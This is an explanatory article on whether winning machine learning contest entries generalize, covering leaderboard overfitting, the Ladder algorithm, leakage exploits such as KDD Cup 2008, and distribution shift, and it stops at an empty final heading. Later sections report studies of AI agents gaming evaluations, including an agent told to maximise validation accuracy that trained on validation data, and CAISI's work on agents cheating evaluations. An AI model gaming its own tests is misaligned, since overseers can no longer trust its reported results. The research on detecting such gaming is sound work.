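# Do winning entries in machine learning competitions generalize beyond the contest?

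## What does it mean for a winning entry to generalize?

A machine learning competition is a public contest in which teams write software for the same task and the organisers rank the entries by a score. Companies, universities, government agencies and academic conferences hold them, usually through a website that collects and scores the entries. Kaggle is the most widely used. Organisers created 519 public competitions in 2025 on Codabench, a smaller site, and the Codabench newsletter reports $269,000 in prize money for that year.

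The winning entry in a contest has the best score on one particular test, but most people who hear of the win want to know whether the entry would also do well elsewhere. If it would, researchers say that it generalizes. The word covers at least four claims, and a contest result is usually evidence about only one or two of them.

### The parts of a contest

In a typical data-science contest, the host divides a dataset into a training set and a test set. Entrants build their models on the training set, which includes the right answers, then submit predictions for the test set, whose answers the host withholds. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes how the host splits the test set in two. One part determines the public leaderboard, which entrants see during the contest. The other part is the final test, which decides the winner. Its scores stay secret until submissions close, and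 Kaggle calls the resulting ranking the private leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, explains that Kaggle shuffles the two parts together, so entrants predict every test example without knowing which ranking it counts towards.

The split is needed because repeated feedback makes a test less reliable. An entrant who tries hundreds of variants and keeps whichever scores best is partly selecting for luck on those particular examples. This inflates the score, an effect called adaptive overfitting. *The Ladder* (2015) points out that a public leaderboard may therefore stop giving an unbiased estimate of how good an entry is. Organisers limit submissions for this reason, which *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) justifies as a way to stop entrants from learning the test answers by trial and error. *Challenge design roadmap*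 (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) goes further and recommends allowing many submissions during a development phase, then a single one on a fresh test set. ARC Prize (2025), a contest to reach 85% accuracy on abstract reasoning puzzles, worked roughly like this. Its live leaderboard used a "semi-private" set of puzzles, and the organisers scored entries for the prize once, on a private set, after the contest closed.

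A final test also has to be large enough. For classification contests, Escalante and colleagues suggest at least N = 100/E test examples, where E is the error rate they expect from the winner. When E is small, the standard error of a measured error rate is about √(E/N), or E/10 for a test of that size. So if an entry's true error rate is 10%, its measured rate on 1,000 examples will typically be between about 9% and 11%. If the top two entries differ by much less than one percentage point, their order may be due to chance.

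The host's purpose also matters, and it varies more than the prize announcements suggest. According to Escalante and colleagues, a recruiting firm wants to find a talented person, a development team wants to compare algorithms for a bottleneck it has already identified, and an academic host hopes for a new method. Some hosts mainly want publicity. *Life beyond the leaderboard*, by Lipstein, a co-founder of the contest company DrivenData, describes cases where the host was interested in more than the first-place entry. After a contest on detecting objects with the limited hardware of a spacecraft, NASA put the second-place entry on a small satellite. The World Bank hired the data scientist who came fifth in its contest on predicting poverty.

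The host has to express this purpose as a scoring metric, usually a single number, which may not capture all of it. Escalante and colleagues give the example of a medical contest scored by plain error rate, which treats sending a sick patient home as no worse than asking a healthy one to take another exam.

### Agents, recommenders and multi-agent environments

Some contests test reinforcement learning agents instead of asking for predictions on a fixed dataset. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, often a game or a simulator. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and training adjusts how it picks actions to increase its total numerical reward. The organisers test the agent by running it on levels (mazes, game maps, power grids) and adding up its reward. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021)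 describes one set-up in which an agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels, with no further training. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the test score.

A recommender system uses the past behaviour of a person and of others to predict which items that person will like. The Netflix Prize, the best-known contest for recommender systems, asked entrants to predict the ratings that users would give to films. The contest scored entries on the accuracy of these predictions, but a film service ultimately cares about what viewers do when they see its suggestions.

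In a multi-agent environment several agents affect one another, so an agent's score depends on the company it is in. Much of the vocabulary comes from Melting Pot, a test suite by researchers at DeepMind. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, call the physical part of the world the substrate: the layout, the objects, the rules by which things move. The focal agents are the copies of a contestant's agent that the organisers are scoring. The background population is everyone else, agents that the organisers supply and do not score for the contestant. An earlier paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), puts the recipe in one line: substrate plus background population equals scenario. If entrants never saw the background population while building their agents, it is a held-out population. (Organisers can also put different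 teams' agents together, which is called cross-play.)

The Melting Pot score is the average reward per focal agent. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the organisers of the contest built on the suite rescaled this score so that the worst of a set of baseline agents scores 0 and the best scores 1. In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents outnumber the strangers. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to work out local customs as they go.

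### Four claims

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem, and that any wider inference needs further assumptions.

Suppose a group of hospitals holds a contest for software that steers delivery carts. Entrants get a simulator with 200 hospital floor plans and several months of delivery requests. Each entry controls all the carts in a simulated building, and its score is the number of deliveries per hour. The hospitals want to put the winning software on real carts.

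The narrowest claim is that the winner does well on new data from the same source. The final test uses the same 200 floor plans, with requests from days the entrants never saw. The winning entry has learned that the surgical wards request linen at six in the morning, and it passes because they also do so on the new days. A random split of the kind Kaggle uses tests only this claim, because both parts of the test set come from the same pool.

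Suppose one of the hospitals now opens a new building. The entry stored good routes for each of the 200 floor plans but cannot find a route on the new building's plan, so it fails on new levels. A final test on unseen floor plans would have revealed this, but not whether the software could take on a new task, such as collecting waste. A claim about "new tasks or levels" means little without a description of how much they differ from those in the contest.

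Suppose the team replaces the stored routes with a proper route-finder, and the carts can now handle any floor plan. In the contest they met only copies of themselves, which all keep left. Then the hospital buys some carts from another manufacturer, and those keep right. When an old cart and a new one meet head-on in a corridor, each waits for the other to move. Agapiou and colleagues designed Melting Pot to detect this type of failure with new partners, where agents have overfitted to one another's behaviour. The 2024 Concordia Contest, for agents built on language models, had a similar aim. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes how entrants got feedback on one set of scenarios during development, and the organisers then assessed the agents on held-out ones. Melting Pot entrants may train on the substrate (the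 physical environment) as much as they like, so a good score is evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar partners, but hardly any evidence that they can handle unfamiliar environments.

Suppose the team fixes the corridor problem too. The remaining claim is that the entry works in the use the host wanted. The simulator ignores spills and counts a delivery even if the bowl arrives empty, so the carts take corners at full speed. In real use they spill the soup, and the nurses switch them off within a week. This claim is the hardest to test inside a contest because both the conditions and the standard of success have changed. Melting Pot has the same weakness. Its main score leaves out how the background agents fare, so a focal agent isn't penalized for doing well at their expense. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the background agents' rewards separately, as a hint of how the focal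 agents might affect people.

The new building, the other manufacturer's carts and the real wards are cases of distribution shift, in which the data or situations differ from those in the entry's test. Some organisers deliberately include a shift in the final test. In a recent deepfake-detection contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, entrants trained on a dataset of about a million face images, and the organisers reserved a separate collection of real-world deepfake incidents for the test.

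An entry can satisfy a more ambitious claim without satisfying the less ambitious ones. If the hospitals own only those 200 buildings and will never build another, the stored routes may serve them well, even if they fail on plan 201. Whether that failure matters depends on what the host wanted.

### Exploits, leakage and specialisation

The same goes for deciding whether a winner has cheated the test. Suppose the simulator counts a delivery whenever a cart crosses a ward's threshold, and an entry wins by rolling a cart back and forth over one doorway. That is a test-setup exploit, meaning a gain in score that comes from a flaw or accident of the test and does not serve the contest's stated aim. This definition is close to the one in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models.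 They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

An entrant can exploit a test by accident, or without breaking any rules, even openly and with the organisers' approval. In the view of NIST, the US standards institute and CAISI's parent agency, a measurement's validity depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated, regardless of what the model understood.

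Leakage is the most common flaw of this sort in data contests. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. In the hospital contest, the organisers might have numbered the requests after sorting them by ward, so that a request's number gives away its destination, which would not happen with real requests. A breast cancer contest in 2008 had a leak of this kind in its patient numbers. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, who won it, report in *Medical Data Mining* (2009) that the pattern also held in the contest's test data. Their entry therefore did well on fresh data from the same source partly by using a clue that they considered useless in practice. They also regarded finding such leaks as part of good data analysis, and it clearly helps in winning contests.

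Leakage and distribution shift both make a score too optimistic, and people confuse them. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish them by the population the claim is about. Leakage means the test misrepresents even that population, while under distribution shift the score may be right for it but too optimistic for another population to which someone applies the result.

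An entry is legitimately specialised when it relies on specific features of the contest task and both the rules and the aim allow it. Organisers often want this kind of specialisation. Escalante and colleagues mention M5, a sales-forecasting contest that ran separate tracks on the same data for single-number forecasts and for estimates of uncertainty. They describe the choice between separate and combined tracks as one between nurturing specialist and generalist algorithms.

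Some behaviour could be either legitimate specialisation or an exploit. Stored routes are legitimate if the hospitals asked for software for their own 200 buildings, but they are an exploit if the hospitals asked for software that works in any hospital and the final test reused the training floor plans only because nobody had drawn new ones. The deciding factor should be the aim that the organisers wrote down before they saw the results.

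### Classing the winners

The closing tally of winners puts each one into one of four classes, by asking these questions in order:

1. Do the entrants' write-up, the code or the organisers' analysis explain how the entry earned its score? If not, the winner is *not determinable from the record*.
2. Do they show that a flaw or accident of the test, of no use to the stated aim, contributed materially to the score? Then it is an *exploit of the test setup*, even if the rest of the entry is sound. "Materially" means that entrants or organisers name the flaw among the main reasons for the score, or that the entry scored lower without it.
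3. Does the entry's advantage rest on particulars of the contest's own task, data, levels or opponents, in a way that the rules and the aim allow? Then it is *specialised but within the aim*.
4. Could a team retrain the same technique for another task of the kind without rewriting it? Then it is a *general method*.

An entry's class describes how it won. Its later performance on new levels or with new partners is a separate finding. A general method can fail in those settings, and a specialised one can be put directly into use.

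The second question is the weak point, because exploits are found only when someone looks. In *Towards impactful challenges*, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023) advise organisers to ask afterwards whether participants solved the intended problem, but concede that the deeper analyses take a lot of time. They also describe an entrant who topped the public leaderboard of a particle physics contest with a script that resubmitted slightly altered entries five times a day. The organisers learned of this by googling, because the entrant had explained it on a personal blog. Escalante and colleagues warn that large prizes can attract people who use loopholes without disclosing them.

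Evaluators who search for cheating or leakage describe their counts as minimums. According to NIST, CAISI had too many transcripts of model behaviour to read by hand, so it used language models to review them for cheating. Hamin and Edelman call the resulting percentages lower bounds. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews documenting leakage that affected 294 scientific papers in 17 fields. They also call this count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking the code.

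A list of documented exploits cannot show how often winners exploit the test. It omits the winners that nobody examined, and it probably over-represents contests where something went wrong in an interesting way, since those are the ones people write about. Estimating the rate would require choosing a set of contests in advance and examining every winner with the same care.

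## How much do entrants overfit the leaderboard?

Data-science contests are the best place to measure leaderboard overfitting, because Kaggle has released the public and final scores of a very large number of submissions. In most of the contests researchers have checked, entries did about as well on the final test as on the public leaderboard. This is somewhat surprising, since an entrant could quite easily inflate a public score deliberately.

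### Luck

The top score on a leaderboard is usually higher than the entry's true accuracy, even if nobody overfits. Suppose 1,000 teams enter a contest with 2,000 test items, every entry has a true accuracy of 80%, and the entries make their mistakes independently. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the best entry would score about 83% on the leaderboard but about 80% on fresh data.

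The winner's score on the final test also tends to be slightly too high because it is the highest of many, even though no entrant had any feedback from that data. To get an unbiased figure, the host has to score the winner again on data that played no part in choosing it.

This problem grows only slowly as entrants are added. A million entries instead of 1,000 would raise the expected top score to a little over 84%. The size of the test set matters more. With 200,000 items, the best of the 1,000 entries would score about 80.3%.

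Real entries also don't make their mistakes independently. Entrants train on the same data, often with the same few software libraries, and their models tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose any two entries are both right or both wrong on 95% of the items, compared with 68% for independent entries of this accuracy. An unusually easy test set then raises all the scores together without changing the ranking. Two entries' scores can differ only because of items that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and there are about 100 of these instead of 640. The best of 1,000 such entries scores about 81% on average, so the similarity removes more than half of the inflation.

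### The boosting attack

So far the entrants have ignored their feedback. In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe what someone could do by using it as aggressively as possible, in a contest where every answer is 0 or 1:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Look up each list's score on the public leaderboard.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the lists kept, and submit the result.

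With 10,000 public items and 1,000 random lists, each list scores 50%, give or take half a percentage point. The attacker keeps the 500 or so lists that score above 50%, which average 50.4%, and submits their majority vote. On a typical item, about 252 of the 500 lists are right, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. The best single list would have reached only about 51.6% by luck. The attacker has learned nothing about the task, so the submission is still right half the time on any other data.

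The inflation from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public items. Inflation from luck alone grows only in proportion to √(log k / n), so repeated feedback can do much more harm than a large field of entrants.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker doesn't need to know which 4,000. The public leaderboard became badly misleading as submissions accumulated, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to chance.

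In a real contest the attack would be slow, since 1,000 submissions take 200 days at five a day. It also wouldn't help anyone win, because the final test would immediately reveal the overfitting. But an honest entrant who tries many variants and blends the ones with the best public scores is doing a mild version of the same thing, perhaps without realising it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose to fix the public leaderboard by publishing less. Their algorithm, which they call the Ladder, uses a fixed step size η, for example one percentage point, and works as follows for each team:

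1. Set the team's best error rate to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the public test data.
3. If this is lower than the team's best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and store it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The boosting attack mostly fails against this algorithm. After the first few random lists, nearly every later list gets the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones scored above half.

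Blum and Hardt also prove a bound on the leaderboard error, which they define as the largest gap at any time between the published best score and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable η, this error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, whatever strategy the entrant follows. The proof relies on the limited number of feedback histories an entrant could see. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and every published improvement is larger than η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. For any one history, the entrant's next submission is fixed in advance, so ordinary sampling theory applies to it, and the proof then adds up the chances of failure over all the histories. Blum and Hardt also show that, because of the luck described above, no method can get the error below order √(log k / n), even if the entrants fix all their submissions beforehand.

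The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points, before multiplying by any constant. Leading entries usually differ by far less than that, so a host could not use the theorem to certify a winner's lead, though it is still useful for understanding how the error grows with the number of submissions.

A fixed step size is also a problem because a value that works at the start of a contest is too coarse near the end. Blum and Hardt therefore offer, as a heuristic, a version that sets the step size automatically. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference.

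Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams, 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones. They recomputed both leaderboards from 1,785 submissions and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle's. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped. Entrants had overfit little in this contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard when there is little overfitting to prevent. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

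The same records show that submissions with different ranks may not differ significantly in performance. Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

The Ladder has a weakness on small test sets, which matters for medical contests, where data is often scarce. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) points out that an entrant learns from every published improvement that the latest change matched the hidden answers, perhaps by chance. The paper describes an attacker who has to predict a number from many measurements, such as features of a brain scan. The attacker submits one simple model per measurement and notes which one caused the last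 improvement in the published score, then keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others, and repeats.

The simulation used 120 samples, about a third of them for the public leaderboard, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the answer. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 on the scale used. After ten rounds, the attacker's public error was about 0.4, while the expected error on the final test was still about 1. This took nearly 10,000 submissions, so any ordinary submission limit would have prevented it.

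Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest making the published score deliberately noisy by averaging results over a few random resamples of the public data. With ten resamples, the noise hid enough of the jumps in score to reduce overfitting considerably. An attacker can still average the noise away by submitting the same model many times, so they also recommend rejecting near-identical submissions. They expect that most participants will not do this.

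### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

Roelofs and colleagues conducted the largest study of whether ordinary entrants overfit, a meta-analysis of the 120 Kaggle classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions and used one of five common scoring metrics. They compared each submission's public score with its private score. When the test data is split randomly between the two, systematically better public scores suggest adaptive overfitting.

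They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, in three increasingly strict ways.

As a coarse check for overfitting, one study plotted public against private accuracy for all submissions in each of 34 contests. If entrants were mostly fitting the public data, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the contests, the two scores rose together.

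They then restricted the plots to the 10% of submissions with the best public scores, where overfitting should be worst. The results were more mixed. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, public accuracy among the top submissions overstated private accuracy by about one percentage point. In a speech recognition contest, it understated private accuracy by a similar amount. Apart from a few outliers, the gaps among top submissions were typically under one point.

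The strictest analysis tested whether the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce. It took each submission's total number of mistakes and computed how often a random split of the test items into public and private sets would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. In most of the largest contests, big gaps were more common than this model predicts, and they were most common among the top 10%. So there probably was some overfitting. But the model treats every submission as if it had its own random split, when all the submissions in a contest share one and similar submissions will deviate together. Also, in a contest with 200,000 test items, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Some contests matched the model closely, which is strong evidence that they had no overfitting.

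Averaged over all its submissions, the typical contest had a gap between −2 and +2 points, centred on zero. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues read the forums and data descriptions for these and found a likely cause in each case:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Host cut time series into pieces and put them in different halves |
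| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Data from only seven people, not split at random |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| PadhAI text classification | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

Kaggle's records don't allow the same statistical tests for the metrics used in the other 86 contests, but the plots looked broadly similar. The exceptions again had unusual set-ups. One host supplied the public and private items in separate files, so entrants knew which were which. Another apparently split the data by date.

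Roelofs and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is not a significant danger in ordinary machine learning practice, and that non-random splits may be the more pressing problem. Their data supports the first claim for large contests with random splits. It is less clear that small contests are exceptions. Theory predicts overfitting when the test set is small, and public scores in such contests are unreliable whatever the cause. But with 90 public items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is over four points, so sampling error alone could produce a large gap between public and private scores. The gap also shrank among the very best submissions in these contests, whereas adaptation would have widened it. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

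"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" also questions whether limiting test set reuse makes machine learning more reliable. Its evidence for this is weaker, because Kaggle limits how often entrants may submit, and finding no overfitting under a limit can't show that the limit was unnecessary.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a later and broader analysis, measured the average difference between each participant's public and private scores across Kaggle's history. The difference was usually about 5–10% of the range of public scores, which is not the same as 5–10 accuracy points. This result is compatible with the smaller gaps in the meta-analysis, because the measure counts differences in both directions, and so includes noise, and because it also covers contests in which the private data came from a later period.

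Most of the extreme cases in Bönisch and Losaria's data have an identifiable cause. A contest on classifying brain tumours from scans had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing. A contest by the trading firm Optiver based its private scores on real stock prices from after submissions had closed.

M5, the sales-forecasting contest, is the most instructive of them because entrants adapted to leaderboard feedback and sales patterns then changed. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years, but sales did not rise in June 2016, so their forecasts were too high. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Randomly splitting data from a single period into public and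 private sets would have hidden this mistake, since the multiplier would have suited both.

### Scores hold up better than ranks

A gap of less than one point matters little for judging an entry's accuracy, but it can easily decide who wins. Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank because noise alone can reorder teams with nearly equal scores.

A well-known example is the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, which physicists ran on Kaggle in 2014. Entrants had to pick out simulated particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson. The public leaderboard used 100,000 of the 550,000 test collisions. The metric estimated the statistical significance of a discovery, and it was noisy because it depended heavily on the relatively few collisions that an entry selected. The team that led the public leaderboard at the end finished about eighth on the private one.

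When a metric is this noisy, a resubmission script like the one Marot, Rousseau and Xu describe picks variants that score well by luck, much as the boosting attack does. The entry that led the public leaderboard still finished eighth of nearly 1,800 teams, so it was very good, though not the best.

### Why is there so little overfitting?

One explanation is that entries resemble one another. Mania and colleagues (2019) proved that reusing a test set is less dangerous when the candidate models mostly agree in their predictions, a result summarised in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the 1,000 entries. A new variant that changes the outcome on only a few items can gain little by luck, so a hundred such variants carry far less risk of overfitting than a hundred independent attempts. The boosting attack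 does so well because its random lists are unrelated to one another.

When Blum and Hardt split the photo contest's private data at random 20 times, the top 50 submissions tended to score either mostly above or mostly below expectations in each split. They concluded that the best submissions used related methods, which failed on roughly the same photos.

Overfitting may also depend on how entrants use the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt note that someone who uses it only to check whether a new submission scores well above the previous best is effectively following the Ladder, even if the site publishes every score to five decimal places. Such an entrant takes very little information from the test set. The M5 teams, by contrast, used the public score to tune a single multiplier.

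Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, which is compatible with the others. A successful entry is usually simple to describe to an expert: a standard type of model, a few settings and a way of preparing the data. Suppose there are M possible descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the test data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every described entry's measured error rate on n test items is within √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)) of its true error rate. If the descriptions are short, M is small, and each can hold little information about individual test items.

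It is hard to test how much data scientists overfit the leaderboard because nobody can make them forget what they learned from it, whereas AI agents can start again with an empty memory.

### Do AI agents overfit more?

AI agents might well overfit the leaderboard, because they can try variants day and night and they optimise whatever score they get. Researchers often test such agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests in which an agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard.

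An agent produces many candidate solutions and normally submits the one that scores best on its own validation data, which it has set aside from the training set. Toledo and colleagues (2025), as reported in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), found that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if the candidate with the best test score were submitted instead. They attributed this gap to overfitting, and found that agents got worse if they searched for too long.

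The gap reflects more than overfitting. A judge who picks the highest test score also benefits from luck on the test set, so some gap would remain even for an agent that never overfitted.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They first let their agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as in the earlier work. Performance peaked early and then declined. They then fixed one split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program did all the scoring, and the agents never saw the answers in the two smaller parts.

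With this change, the decline disappeared. Under self-reported scores, the average agent ranked at the 57th percentile of the Kaggle leaderboard after 24 hours and slightly lower after 72 hours. With the fixed evaluation, it ranked at the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the final submission, using either the 10% that had guided the search or the 10% that the search had not used. If the agents had been overfitting, the first method should have done clearly worse over time, but the difference was marginal. The earlier decline therefore seems to have come mostly from unreliable measurement. When each candidate has its own validation split, some get an easy one, and a bug in the scoring code can give a poor solution a perfect score. The search then builds on solutions whose scores are too high.

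This is selection for luck again, but with much noisier scores than a contest leaderboard would provide. The researchers add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power. That seems right, because the agents tested far fewer candidates than the boosting attack would need. Training a model can take hours, which limited how many they could test even with eight processors.

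Bertran and colleagues looked for overfitting on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predictions from census data. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, and saw only the model's score on hidden validation data. On all eight tasks, that score stayed close to the model's score on a further set of data that the agent never got feedback from.

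They also tested their explanation that good strategies have short descriptions. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent then received this note and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. Its model matched the explorer's score to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. Without a note, a fresh agent did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight.

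In a second experiment, which used a stricter version of the Ladder, the explorer learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best, not the score. It did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. So the agents apparently gained little from the exact scores, which an entrant would need in order to overfit.

For the yes-or-no feedback, with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues could formally guarantee that the measured accuracies in five classification tasks were within about 0.6 to 2.5 points of the true values. The actual gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. The guarantee for the short notes is much looser. With 5,000 validation items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula allows a gap of about 20 points for a 32-token note. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this. Most strings of 32 tokens are gibberish, so an agent might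 realistically write far fewer notes than the formula assumes. The success of the fresh agents is therefore good evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

An explanation like this should also fail when an agent does overfit, and the researchers ran stress tests to check this. They gave the explorer full access to the validation examples and told it to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, which rewards memorising. The explorer often trained on the validation examples themselves (the next section covers this kind of deliberate copying). At 38 of 102 checkpoints, its validation score was more than 10% better than its score on unseen data.

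Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains, even with notes of 128 tokens. Early in a run, their scores tracked the explorer's validation scores, but once the explorer began to exploit the validation data, they tracked its performance on unseen data instead. Bertran and colleagues used this to build a detector that flags a checkpoint if a fresh agent falls more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score. It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

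A contest organiser could use the same check on a suspicious entry by asking someone to rebuild it from a short description. But the stress tests involved blatant exploitation, and they don't show that the detector would catch an inflation of one or two points, which is usually the difference between first and second place. Neither experiment fully rules out leakage, because several of the datasets are old and public, and the language model may have seen some of the validation data in its own training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but say that fresh datasets would be a better test.

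On present evidence, agents that can see only a score overfit about as little as Kaggle's human entrants. They may overfit a lot if they can see the answers, particularly when told to maximise the score.

### Data from another source

All of these comparisons use final test data from the same source as the public data, so they show only whether a winning entry generalizes to new data from that source. Public and private scores can match and still both overestimate how well the entry would perform on data from other sources.

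*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that assesses damage to buildings, describes generalization to unseen events and regions as an open difficulty. If a contest host split images of one hurricane at random into training and test sets, even a large final test would not show how well entries work on the next hurricane. Some hosts use different material for the final test, as OpenAI did with the game levels in its Sonic contest.

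In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and several partners ran on Kaggle in 2019 and 2020, entrants had to recognise videos in which software had replaced a person's face. Facebook had hired actors to make the training videos. For the final test it used 10,000 new clips, about half of them from the internet rather than its own recordings. The best entry on the public test set classified 82.56% of the videos correctly. The winning entry classified 65.18% correctly on the final test, where guessing would give about 50%.

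The two figures belong to different entries, but the winner had the best final result, so the public leader presumably lost a similar amount. Some of the 17-point difference may be adaptive overfitting. But in the Kaggle meta-analysis, adaptive overfitting typically caused gaps of less than one point, so most of the drop probably came from the change in the videos. If the final test had used only more clips of the hired actors, much of the drop would not have appeared.

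The PANDA challenge of 2020 had a milder outcome. Entrants built software to grade prostate cancer from images of tissue samples, using more than 10,000 biopsies from two European medical centres. The organisers then selected algorithms from 15 teams and ran them on samples from other sources in the United States and Europe. They measured agreement with specialist pathologists on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The algorithms averaged 0.931 on data from the contest's own sources, 0.862 on the outside data from the United States and 0.868 on the outside data from Europe.

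The algorithms still worked on tissue from other centres, though not as well as the contest data had suggested. Part of the drop may be due to grading, because different pathologists graded the outside samples and pathologists do not always agree. A contest whose images and reference grades come from the same few centres cannot separate the effect of new tissue from the effect of new graders.

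## Which flaws in the test have top entries exploited, and how often?

Some scores are too high because an entrant noticed something wrong with the test and used it. In several well-documented contests, that entrant won. (Contests between agents allow further tricks, such as collusion among one team's entries or behaviour hard-coded for known scenarios.)

### Clues left in the data

The breast cancer contest mentioned earlier, KDD Cup 2008, used mammograms from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software from the host, Siemens, had marked about 100,000 suspicious spots on the images and described each with 117 numbers. In the first task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. In the second, they listed as many healthy patients as they could, and including a single patient with cancer disqualified the list.

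The data also included each patient's identification number, which should have been meaningless. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, the winning team, report in *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008) that the numbers fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
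| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team gave its model the patient's group as an extra input. On the team's own test data, this raised the score for the first task from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a maximum of 0.1. Further refinements raised it to 0.0930, so the leak accounted for about half of the total improvement over the basic model.

The leak decided the second task. Without the patient numbers, the team's models typically put someone with cancer among the first 200 or so patients on the healthy list. With the numbers, the first such mistake came around 1,100 patients down the list. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and attributes the "huge gap" between it and the next best list to the leak.

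Perlich and colleagues found the pattern by exploring the data with few preconceptions. They guessed that Siemens had pooled patients from different hospitals. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have fixed the test, because the images also contained information about their origin. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict a patient's group from the 117 image measurements, using only spots that were not cancerous. It reached an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest group and 0.75 for the highest. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Since cancer was much more common in some groups than in others, every entrant's model may have benefited without anyone knowing.

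The same core team also won a contest that year on diagnosing pneumonia from hospital files. The hosts had removed from the data some of the diagnosis codes they had used to define the right answers, and entrants could detect the removal.

### Getting hold of the answers

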